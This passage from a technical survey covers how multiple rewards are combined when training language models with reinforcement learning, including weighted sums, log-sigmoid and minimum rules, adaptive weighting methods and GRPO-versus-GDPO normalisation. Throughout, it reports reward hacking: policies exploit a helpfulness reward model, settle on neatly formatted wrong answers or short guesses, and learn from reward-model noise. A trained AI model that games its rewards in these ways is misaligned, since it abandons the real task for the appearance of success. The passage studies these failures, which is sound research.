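These correspond to probabilities of 12% and 53% of being good on both attributes. The slope of the curve accounts for the difference. At a centred score of −2, a small improvement raises u by almost the same amount, while at 4 it raises u by only about a fiftieth as much.

The independence assumption is that, once the prompt and the answer are fixed, a verdict on helpfulness carries no information about the verdict on safety. Helpful answers can still be less safe on the whole. If each verdict has a 70% chance of being favourable, independence makes the chance that both are favourable 49%. Without independence, that chance could be as high as 70% if the verdicts always agree, or as low as 40% if they clash as often as possible. The assumption fails badly for two models of the same preference, because both estimate the same verdict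 and adding their transformed scores wrongly turns a 70% chance into 49%.

Subtracting the reference also removes the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores, which would otherwise shift the output to a different part of the curve on every prompt, but it doesn't correct the scale. The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero, and the scores of pictures A and B are so close that, with reference scores midway between them, the transformation only halves B's lead. The curve works as derived only if each component reward is in Bradley-Terry units, where a gap of 2.2 means that 90% of raters prefer the higher-scoring output. The share of objects that a detector finds isn't in those units.

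### What the transformed sums achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 chatbot, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. They trained the reward models on public dialogues in which people had compared two replies. They then optimised the chatbot with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at many strengths of the KL penalty. Separately, they tested best-of-k sampling with up to 191 candidates. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a chatbot that alternated between answers that excelled only at one and answers that excelled only at the other would have failed.

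Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings of the plain sum and reported the best. The transformed sum still won more often in both procedures, at every level of KL divergence. At low divergence there was little reward hacking to prevent, so they attribute that part of the gain to better balance within each answer. At high divergence the plain sum's win rate fell and the gap became much wider. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' mistakes.

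Their appendix describes how adding a second reward made reward hacking worse. Under the plain sum, the policy produced answers with extremely high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. To keep its helpfulness score up as well, it exploited the helpfulness model more than it had when trained on helpfulness alone. The transformation reduced this because raising an already high score added little to the total. In separate runs with one reward each, the transformation also made two known shortcuts rarer: formatting answers as lists, and telling people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

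Both steps of the transformation were necessary. On the helpfulness task, subtracting the reference without applying the curve changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the exact solution. Applying the curve with a fixed reference of zero did worse than using the raw reward.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a different curve, based on how economists model diminishing returns. In their best setting, a score r above zero becomes log(r + 1), and a score below zero is doubled. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added helpfulness unchanged. If harmlessness is the second number in the earlier example, (4, −2) now scores 0 and (1, 1) scores 1.69. They tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using an equally weighted sum as the baseline. When an AI judge expressed a preference, it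 chose the new model's answers as more harmless 75% of the time and as more helpful 52% of the time. However, doubling negative harmlessness scores also gives harmlessness more weight overall, so a plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared such curves on a single reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They trained another 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had an AI judge compare its answers with the starting model's, correcting for answer length. A model no better than the starting one would win 50% of the comparisons.

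| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass over the data |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, minus a reference | 47.6% |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, minus a reference | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented a total collapse but left the model slightly worse than it began. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. The log-sigmoid is bounded only from above. They argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. This fits their finding that shaping mattered less under GRPO, which has no critic. The two sigmoid-based methods also used different references, so the choice of curve may not explain the whole difference between them. With a Qwen3 model, the raw reward did not cause a collapse.

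These results don't show that developers should add up plain sigmoids when they have several rewards. The sigmoids of z and −z always sum to 1, so an output with centred scores of (8, −8) would tie with one at (0, 0). Summing log-sigmoids instead gives those outputs −8.00 and −1.39. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which stops an excellent score on one attribute from making up for a terrible one on another. Developers have to trade that protection against the stability that Fu and colleagues wanted.

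### Taking the minimum

A blunter way to stop a high reward from offsetting a low one is to use the lowest component reward as the score. The outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then score 0, and the balanced output scores 0.45. Mixing the two extreme outputs no longer helps, because the mix also averages 0. The table compares the minimum with the other rules on centred scores.

| Centred scores | Plain sum | Sum of log-sigmoids | Sum of sigmoids | Minimum |
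|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | −2.15 | 1.10 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.63 | 1.46 | 1 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | −0.33 | 1.71 | 1 |
| (8, −8) | 0 | −8.00 | 1.00 | −8 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0 |

When one score is far below its reference, the log-sigmoid sum nearly equals the minimum. The two differ when both scores are acceptable, because raising the scores from (1, 1) to (4, 1) increases the log-sigmoid sum but not the minimum.

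The minimum is as sensitive to scale as the weighted sum, but in the opposite direction, because the reward that uses the smaller numbers determines the result. Picture A's lowest score is 0.33 and picture B's is 0.29, so A now wins, and the large gap in the detector's scores has no effect.

The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters. A related rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, sets a target for each reward and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) applies it to a policy's average rewards, with a smoothed version to avoid abrupt switches between rewards. That helps when one reward's average lags behind, but by this measure the mixture of extremes, at (0.5, 0.5), still beats the balanced output. The rule also needs sensible targets. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of resource-allocation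 problems, had to estimate them during training, but found the smoothed version the most robust of the rules it tested on strongly dented fronts.

Li and colleagues tested both the minimum and the log-sigmoid with rewards that are either 0 or 1. With these rewards, the log-sigmoid makes no difference. If it turns 0 into a and 1 into b, the sum of two rewards is 2a, a + b or 2b for outputs with no, one or two successes. These sums are evenly spaced, like 0, 1 and 2. Group normalisation removes the shift and the scale, so every advantage is the same as under the plain sum. The training results were consistent with this. The larger Qwen3 model ended with an accuracy of 20.0% under the log-sigmoid and 20.7% under the plain sum.

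The minimum of two binary rewards is 1 only if an answer earns both. In one test, Li and colleagues combined correctness with a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so the minimum could be 1 only on those problems. The smaller model stalled, solving 39% of problems within four attempts, compared with 48% when trained on correctness alone. The larger model fell to 5% and gave negative answers 76% of the time.

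Correctness and brevity are compatible, so rewarding the minimum of the two scores should have worked better for them. Two Llama models trained this way did keep reasoning within the length limit, though less accurately than with correctness alone. Both Qwen3 models fell back on nine-token guesses, which were correct and short 12.5% of the time for the smaller model and 20.5% for the larger. When Li and colleagues rewarded the same two models for correctness, with a bonus for brevity only if the answer was right, those shares were 16.4% and 33.2%. Both models could therefore have learned policies that scored higher on the minimum, but training on the minimum did not produce them.

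## How a fixed weighted sum can trap training in a local optimum

A fixed weighted sum can pull a policy away from the quality that matters most, even when every component reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain that easy rewards improve first and raise the total, and the policy then stops producing the outputs from which it could learn the hard attribute. They call this shortcut lock-in and propose changing the weights during training to avoid it.

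### How the shortcut takes over

Their main example trains a language model on mathematics problems with three component rewards:

- Accuracy pays 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- Format pays 1 if the response consists of a marked reasoning block followed by a marked answer block, and 0 otherwise.
- Length pays 1 up to 2,800 tokens and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

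With equal weights, different reward profiles can have the same sum. If the rewards are listed in the order correctness, format, length, a correct answer that fails on format and length, (1, 0, 0), ties with a wrong answer that only has the right format, (0, 1, 0). A wrong answer that earns both easy rewards, (0, 1, 1), scores 2, higher than the correct answer's 1.

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a problem, of which seven are (0, 1, 1) and one is (1, 0, 0). The mean score is 1.875. The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, is 0.354. The advantages are

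correct answer: (1 − 1.875) / 0.354 = −2.47
each wrong answer: (2 − 1.875) / 0.354 = +0.35

The update therefore makes the only correct answer less likely. When the other seven answers in a group of eight have the same score, group normalisation gives this one an advantage of plus or minus 2.47, however large the gap between the scores. The weights determine only the sign, which is positive if accuracy has more weight than format and length combined.

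Other correct answers do better. If seven of the eight rollouts are (0, 1, 1) and the other is (1, 0, 1), all eight score 2 and every advantage is zero. If the other is (1, 1, 1), its advantage is +2.47. A fully good answer therefore always scores higher than the shortcut, but the policy has to produce one before training can reinforce it. If 10% of rollouts are fully good, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one. That share falls to 8% if 1% of rollouts are fully good, and to 0.8% if 0.1% are. A group made up entirely of (0, 1, 1) answers provides no training signal for accuracy or anything else.

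A policy improves on the easy rewards first because they give faster and more frequent feedback. It can learn one response template and use it on every problem, but it has to work out each answer separately. *DRPO* (2025), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, found similar reversals in existing methods. In its worked examples, every length reward it examined gave some misleading advantages once combined with correctness, and one method pushed the policy in the wrong direction in 6 of 10 cases.

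### The mathematics experiment

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO for one pass over 10,000 problems, using groups of eight and equal weights on the accuracy, format and length rewards. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards rose by a combined 0.70, about four times the drop in accuracy. Responses that scored 0 on accuracy and 1 on both format and length soon dominated the rollouts, and responses became much shorter.

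The length reward doesn't directly favour very short responses, since a 200-token response earns no more than a 2,800-token one. But a response that runs into the 3,000-token limit loses the length reward and usually the format reward too, because it never reaches the closing tag. A quick guess avoids both losses. After training, the length and format scores were nearly identical, at 96.6 and 96.5 on the MATH-500 benchmark and 93.4 each on problems from the AIME competition. Both rewards largely measured whether the response finished within the limit, so equal weights gave finishing about two thirds of the total weight.

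Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH-500 and on two sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME. The average was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed equal weights and 60.7% after training with their adaptive weights. With fixed weights, the model therefore lost some of its existing ability, though it still solved 72% of MATH-500, down from 86%.

The effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started out much weaker, went from 8.5% to 15.9% accuracy with fixed equal weights and to 18.6% with adaptive ones. Its format and length scores were about 97 under both methods, so the easy rewards didn't stop accuracy from rising.

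These figures come from one training run per method. The AIME set also has only 30 different problems, so each is worth about 3.3 points. Each problem was repeated 32 times, but the repetitions add little information because the model always chose its most probable next token. The AMC result is more reliable. Accuracy on the 83 AMC problems was 33.8% with fixed weights and 63.6% with adaptive weights, a difference of about 25 problems.

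### Setting weights from progress

Yuan and colleagues call their method Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). It starts from equal weights and, in the mathematics runs, recalculates them after every training step:

1. It updates a running average of each reward, made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the new batch's mean. It tracks the variance in the same way.
2. It measures each reward's shortfall as S = softplus(5 × (average across all rewards − this reward's average)). The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth curve that stays near zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z.
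3. It measures volatility as V = 1 + standard deviation / mean.
4. It measures recent progress as P = softplus(−5 × latest change in the running average), which is larger for a reward that has stalled or fallen.
5. It multiplies S, V and P for each reward, then rescales the results so that the weights average one.

Suppose accuracy has settled at 0.20 and format and length at 0.95 each. Accuracy then has S = 2.58 and V = 3.00, while format and length each have S of about 0.25 and V of about 1.23. P is the same for all three and cancels out. The weights become 2.78 for accuracy and 0.11 each for format and length. In the group of eight, the correct answer now scores 2.78 and the wrong ones 0.22, so the correct answer's advantage changes from −2.47 to +2.47.

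The three signals partly overlap. For a reward that is always 0 or 1, the mean determines the standard deviation, so a high "volatility" is just another sign that the reward is low. The progress signal is usually weak. If a batch's mean is 0.1 above the running average, the average moves by 0.01 and the reward's priority falls by less than 4%. Removing this signal still lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 57.1%, but most of that drop is equivalent to missing about three more AIME problems, and much of it may be variation between runs.

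The other settings that Yuan and colleagues tried gave accuracies of 54.5% to 59.1%. All of these were well above the accuracy with fixed equal weights, but the two lowest were slightly below that of the untrained model. Most of AMRP's benefit in this experiment therefore came from avoiding the damage done by the fixed weights.

### Citations and correlated rewards

The same imbalance appeared when the model answered questions from supplied passages and cited them. One reward measured whether the answer contained the expected facts, and the other whether the cited passages supported it. In one case the passages gave the answer as "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him.

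The table shows both models' results on two question sets, ASQA and ELI5. Each cell gives correctness followed by citation quality, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and questions | Before training | Fixed equal weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | 52.1 / 57.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | 22.2 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 44.6 | 23.5 / 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 45.8 / 54.7 | 60.0 / 90.3 | 66.1 / 93.8 |
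| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 21.7 / 38.9 | 14.8 / 71.7 | 65.3 / 77.0 |

Fixed weights lowered correctness on ELI5 but raised both correctness and citation quality on ASQA. AMRP scored higher than fixed weights on both measures in all four rows, so its higher correctness here did not require lower citation quality.

The last ELI5 result needs more checking. In *DRBO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two other Llama models on these question sets, and none of the models' ELI5 correctness scores exceeded about 19%. Yuan and colleagues tested their models with the same automatic checkers that had supplied the training rewards, so the rise to 65.3% could reflect better answers or text that exploits the checker. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP doesn't protect against a flawed reward.

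In open-ended conversation, AMRP beat fixed equal weights by only 0.6 points with Qwen3 and 0.5 with Llama on a 100-point scale. The rewards were ArmoRM's heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were strongly correlated, so their weights mattered little. ArmoRM also scored the results.

### Other adaptive rules

Chen and colleagues had already proposed two ways to change the weights during training, which they called dynamic reward balancing optimization (DRBO). The "inverse" version gives more weight to rewards with low average scores. The "delta" version favours rewards that have recently improved most, which is the opposite of AMRP's progress signal. In their citation experiments, overall scores ranged from 1.0 points below to 1.5 points above the result with equal weights.

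Chen and colleagues found larger differences in their test on eight online-shopping tasks. For Llama-3-8B, equal weights lowered the average score from 48.3 to 45.9, while the inverse rule raised it to 51.6. With the inverse rule, a smaller Llama model's score fell slightly, from 36.9 to 36.3. It reached 39.3 only when they also doubled the preset weight of one task, so the rule still needed a person to decide which tasks mattered more.

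He, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule in *SAW* called stage-aware dynamic weighting. Each reward's share of the weight is proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. They argue that once a policy has nearly mastered an attribute, the remaining differences in that attribute's score are mostly noise.

In the tool-calling experiment, the model learned in the opposite order from the mathematics experiment. Correctness levelled off around steps 25 to 30, and format improved only afterwards. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the larger scale probably helped correctness dominate the sum. An adaptive rule shifts weight towards whichever reward is lagging, so it raises the weight on format here, whereas in the mathematics experiment it helped accuracy.

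SAW raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and training algorithm, and lengthened each training step by less than 3%. When He and colleagues timed a gradient-based method from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, it lengthened each step by 159% to 189% because it computes a separate update direction for every reward.

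Saturation-aware reweighting comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. It normalises each reward separately within the group and then multiplies the resulting advantage by

chosen weight × (1 − s)^γ

where s is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets how strongly the method discounts rewards that are nearly full. Suppose length is at 95% of its maximum and correctness at 50%, and a short wrong answer gains twice as much from length as it loses on correctness. Training reinforces that answer when γ is below 0.30 and discourages it when γ is higher.

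The next table applies the rules to the earlier example, with accuracy at 0.20 and format and length both at 0.95. The DRBO row uses the inverse rule on the raw scores and leaves out the term that Chen and colleagues add for rarely sampled rewards. All weights are rescaled to average one.

| Rule | Accuracy weight | Format and length weights, each | Advantage of the lone correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
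| Fixed equal weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.47 |
| DRBO, inverse | 1.34 | 0.83 | −2.47 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 2.40 | 0.30 | +2.47 |
| SAW | 2.44 | 0.28 | +2.47 |
| AMRP | 2.78 | 0.11 | +2.47 |

DRBO's inverse rule moves the weights in the right direction but not far enough to change the sign. This fits its modest accuracy of 43.5% in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics test.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with rewards for correctness and length. The model's average accuracy was 47.8% before training. Normalising the rewards separately and combining them with fixed weights reduced it to 42.6%, while SAW reached 47.4% and saturation-aware reweighting 49.9%. SAW and saturation-aware reweighting both cut the average response from 2,212 tokens to about 855. Each figure is the average of only two or three training runs, and the runs for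 saturation-aware reweighting vary by about two points, so its lead over SAW is uncertain. Summing the rewards under GRPO gave 33.2%, but that run also had a format reward and a KL penalty, so the result isn't directly comparable.

Adaptive rules treat a low score the same way whether the policy needs more practice or the reward is faulty. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting 30% of the length rewards to zero at random, which made length look harder to satisfy than it was. The method proposed in *DVAO* (2026), which bases weights on the variance of each reward, lost 10.2 points of correctness, nearly all its gain from training. Fixed weights with separate normalisation lost 5.9 points, and saturation-aware reweighting lost between 2.1 and 2.7. Compared with fixed weights, adaptive weights made the damage worse in one case and milder in the other, although each result came from a single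 run.

Another problem is that reward model scores have an arbitrary zero point. If a reward has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, SAW's ratio of standard deviation to mean is 2. Adding 1 to every score changes no preference but cuts the ratio to 0.33. Saturation-aware reweighting needs a maximum score, which a Bradley-Terry model doesn't have. These methods suit rewards with fixed limits, and developers have to rescale other rewards first.

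Some methods rely less on the training scores. *MetaRubric* (2026), which trains on written checklists, uses a separate grading pass to find the criteria that the policy still fails. It starts from a preset order of importance and groups similar criteria so that a few errors don't change the weights much. *JudgePanel* (2026), a method for training an AI judge, sets a target for each reward and adjusts its weight according to how far the reward is from that target. It reports better results than with fixed weights. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) trains a language model to plan images and a diffusion model to draw them, and changes the reward weights on a schedule set by the training step.

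### Reward hacking or badly chosen weights?

The case against fixed weights in the mathematics experiment depends on how much accuracy matters. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, averaged over the three benchmarks. The last column is the plain average of the three scores, which fixed equal weights are supposed to maximise.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal average |
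|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy counted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed equal weights beat AMRP by 75.4 to 66.8 on the equal average, so a developer who valued accuracy, format and length equally should prefer the fixed-weight model. Most people would not prefer it, because a neatly formatted wrong answer is of little use. On AIME, the fixed-weight model kept to the format and length limits about 93% of the time but was right only 7% of the time. If accuracy matters most to the developer, equal weights did not reflect the developer's priorities in the first place.

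Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting, where the training reward covers the right attributes but gives them the wrong relative importance. They treat it as one cause of reward hacking. They compared agents of different sizes trained on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemics, diabetes treatment and a video game. Larger agents did worse on the true objective under one of the four misweighted rewards, compared with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or too little. In these experiments, misweighting therefore led to reward hacking less often than the other flaws did.

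The mathematics result counts as reward hacking if the sum was meant to represent problem-solving ability, since the sum rose while that ability fell. But each component reward was an accurate measure of its own target. "Misweighting" is the more useful description because different weights might have helped, whereas a more accurate format checker would not have.

Equal weights were also a weak baseline. *CanvasAnneal* (2026), which trains language models that generate text by diffusion, gives correctness four times the weight of format on mathematics problems and ten times on a number puzzle. Yuan and colleagues tried only one fixed alternative, with weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Under those weights, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both score 1.5, so the correct answer in the group of eight is no longer penalized, but it isn't reinforced either. They did not test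 fixed weights under which the correct answer would clearly score higher.

A heavier fixed weight on correctness might not have been enough. Even with a weight of 0.9, one of the models trained by Li, Woo and colleagues ended up guessing, because when every answer in a group is wrong, only the easy reward determines the advantages. Adaptive weights have the same weakness under GRPO.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that adaptive rules often just produce a different trade-off. With separate normalisation and fixed weights, their model scored 0.448 for correctness and 0.997 for length, a total of 1.445. As γ rose from 0.25 to 1, correctness rose from 0.476 to 0.540 and length fell from 0.986 to 0.899, but the total stayed between 1.44 and 1.46. In the citation results, however, AMRP improved both rewards at once, which a change in priorities alone doesn't explain.

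### A trap or slow learning?

A policy is at a local optimum if small changes can't raise its training score even though a better policy exists. The mathematics experiment gives good evidence that a better policy existed. DRBO's delta version had a higher equal-weight average than the fixed equal-weight run on all three benchmarks, so the fixed-weight run fell short even under the weighting it was trained with. Doubling the weight on accuracy also raised all three averages. AMRP's result doesn't add to this evidence because its equal-weight average was lower.

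It is less clear whether small changes could have improved the fixed-weight policy. If a policy has a separately adjustable probability for every possible output, moving a little probability from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1) always raises the sum, so the shortcut is not a local optimum. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a proof that training such a policy with exact gradients eventually reaches the best behaviour.

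Training may take a very long time to move to the better kind of output. With only these two kinds, the gradient towards the better one is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%, so learning starts about 250 times more slowly in the second case. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that in some problems with many successive decisions, the delay grows exponentially or faster, even with exact gradients. GRPO has to estimate its gradients from groups of samples, and many groups may contain no good answer.

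A neural network can't adjust every output separately, because the same parameters affect many of them. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, show what can follow in a small example with two tasks and one shared parameter. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, the first changes at a rate of

2 × [J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂)

and the second follows the same formula with the two swapped. At success rates of 10% and 40%, the rates of change are −0.005 and +0.094. The weaker task gets worse while the stronger one improves, although the objective is simply their sum. Once the policy has nearly mastered the stronger task, the weaker one starts to recover, but very slowly because successes have become so rare.

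The slow stretch lies near a saddle point, where progress almost stops but a direction of improvement remains. On a training curve, it can look like a local optimum. Schaul and colleagues found that the slow stretches disappeared when the tasks shared no parameters or when the training samples didn't depend on the current policy. Their example is only an analogy for the mathematics run, because it has separate tasks, while Yuan and colleagues' rewards all score the same answer.

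Yuan and colleagues call the shortcut a local optimum, but their experiment shows only that it lasted through one pass over the data. If accuracy eventually recovered after much longer training with the same weights, that would show the policy had been learning slowly. A trap would be more likely if accuracy stayed low over several long runs.

Fixed equal weights also did much less damage with other training algorithms. The same Qwen3 model averaged 37.5% accuracy under GRPO, 54.3% under PPO and 52.5% under GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. Despite the 15-point accuracy gap between GRPO and GDPO, their equally weighted averages were almost the same, at 75.4 and 74.9. The severity of the collapse therefore depended on both the weights and how the algorithm turned the rewards into advantages.

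## Instability when several rewards are normalised together

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can destabilise training when the reward is a sum of several scores. The division can erase real differences between reward profiles, which loses signal. It can also turn a trivial difference in score into a full-sized update, which amplifies noise. Some runs collapse, with answer length and accuracy falling together. These problems need separate fixes, because a fix for lost signal can amplify noise.

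### Lost signal

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of information with two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. When one rollout receives neither reward, the totals are (0, 1) if the other receives one and (0, 2) if it receives both. GRPO gives advantages of (−0.7071, 0.7071) in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Totals of (1, 2) produce the same advantages, and any tie produces zeros, so the six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order, lead to only two different updates.

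Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. The advantages are then (−0.5, 0.5) for totals of (0, 1) and (−1, 1) for (0, 2). Liu and colleagues found that this preserves only slightly more distinctions than GRPO when the group has more rollouts or the sum has more rewards. Their own method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
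2. Add up the normalised rewards of each rollout, multiplying them by weights if some matter more than others.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation.

After the second step, totals of (0, 1) still give (−0.7071, 0.7071), but (0, 2) gives (−1.4142, 1.4142), because each of the two rewards contributes 0.7071. The third step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards and keeps the second pair twice as large as the first. Wang and colleagues point out in their work on saturation-aware reweighting that the subtraction in this step changes nothing, because the sums already average zero within each group. Liu and colleagues found that runs without the third step sometimes failed to converge.

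*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that summing rewards before normalising them gives many different combinations of rewards the same advantage, even when the rewards are continuous rather than 0 or 1. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that normalising each reward separately substantially reduces the share of rollout pairs in a group whose advantages are almost identical.

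But a tie is not always a mistake. A developer who gives two rewards equal weight has decided that earning either one is equally good. GDPO breaks such ties according to how rare each success is within the group. Suppose one of eight answers is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three fail on both. The first five each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.72. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the correct answer 1.54 and the well-formatted wrong answers 0.58. This is useful if the rare success is also the important one, but the preference comes from the group's statistics, not the developer.

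GDPO also fails to break some ties. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. But the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which sum to zero for every rollout. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout.

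GDPO still penalises the only correct answer in the mathematics example of shortcut lock-in, where seven answers had the reward profile (0, 1, 1) for accuracy, format and length, and one had (1, 0, 0). Separate normalisation gives the correct answer +2.47 for accuracy and −2.47 each for format and length, for a total of −2.47. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still pull the same parameters in different directions.

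### How GDPO compares with GRPO

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt, and repeated each run five times. The table gives the average results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a public benchmark.

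| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

The smaller model did not learn the format at all when rewards were normalised without dividing by the standard deviation. The difference in scale between the format and correctness rewards may be enough to explain this, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of instability. When all the rollouts for a prompt are equally correct, only format separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to the size a correctness difference would have. Without the division, a format difference produces an update at most a sixth as large as the update from the largest correctness difference.

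The mathematics experiment used a correctness reward and a length reward, which was 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. On the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO. Under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

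The next table gives accuracy before training, after GRPO and after GDPO. The average covers five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME.

| Model | Average: before / GRPO / GDPO | AIME: before / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7 / 51.8 / 55.0 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0 / 68.3 / 68.9 | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8 / 70.6 / 70.9 | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 |

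Most of GDPO's gain over GRPO is in the smallest model, although according to the paper's abstract GDPO outperforms GRPO consistently. GRPO was slightly more accurate on MATH and OlympiadBench with the 7B model, and on AMC and Minerva with Qwen3. The two methods tied on MATH with Qwen3. But GDPO kept more responses within the length limit in all of these comparisons.

On AIME, all three models were less accurate after either kind of training than before it. The length limit is the likely reason, since between 71% and 92% of the models' AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens before training. Better normalisation can't make up for a limit that is too short for the reasoning a problem needs. However, when GDPO gave the length reward only for correct answers, the 7B model reached 57.7%, above its original score.

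In a coding experiment with three rewards, models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed almost the same share of test cases. The GDPO models' error rate was 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points lower, and fewer of their responses were too long.

GDPO's lead over GRPO varies widely in other groups' comparisons. In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, GDPO ended 15 points ahead of GRPO, whose accuracy had collapsed. In *CorrGRPO*'s coding experiments, where GRPO did not collapse, GDPO was within 0.2 points of it for three model sizes and 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Normalising rewards separately therefore seems to help most when GRPO is failing badly.

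Ichihara and colleagues proposed a similar method before GDPO, in September 2025, which rescales rewards by their variance. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, independently arrived at GDPO's first two steps without the batch step. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars, with one reward for the right label and one for format. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than with GRPO, so the batch step isn't always necessary, at least with two rewards.

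### Amplified noise

Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.306 exactly the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the differences between the small scores are noise in a reward model, the policy learns from the noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and says it causes reward hacking in image generators, whose reward models often give similar pictures nearly equal scores.

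Summing the rewards before normalising can hide this problem, because a reward with a larger spread outweighs the small differences in a nearly tied one. Normalising each reward separately makes it reappear. In the table, correctness is 0 or 1, and the style scores are nearly equal. The last column shows GDPO's sums before the batch step.

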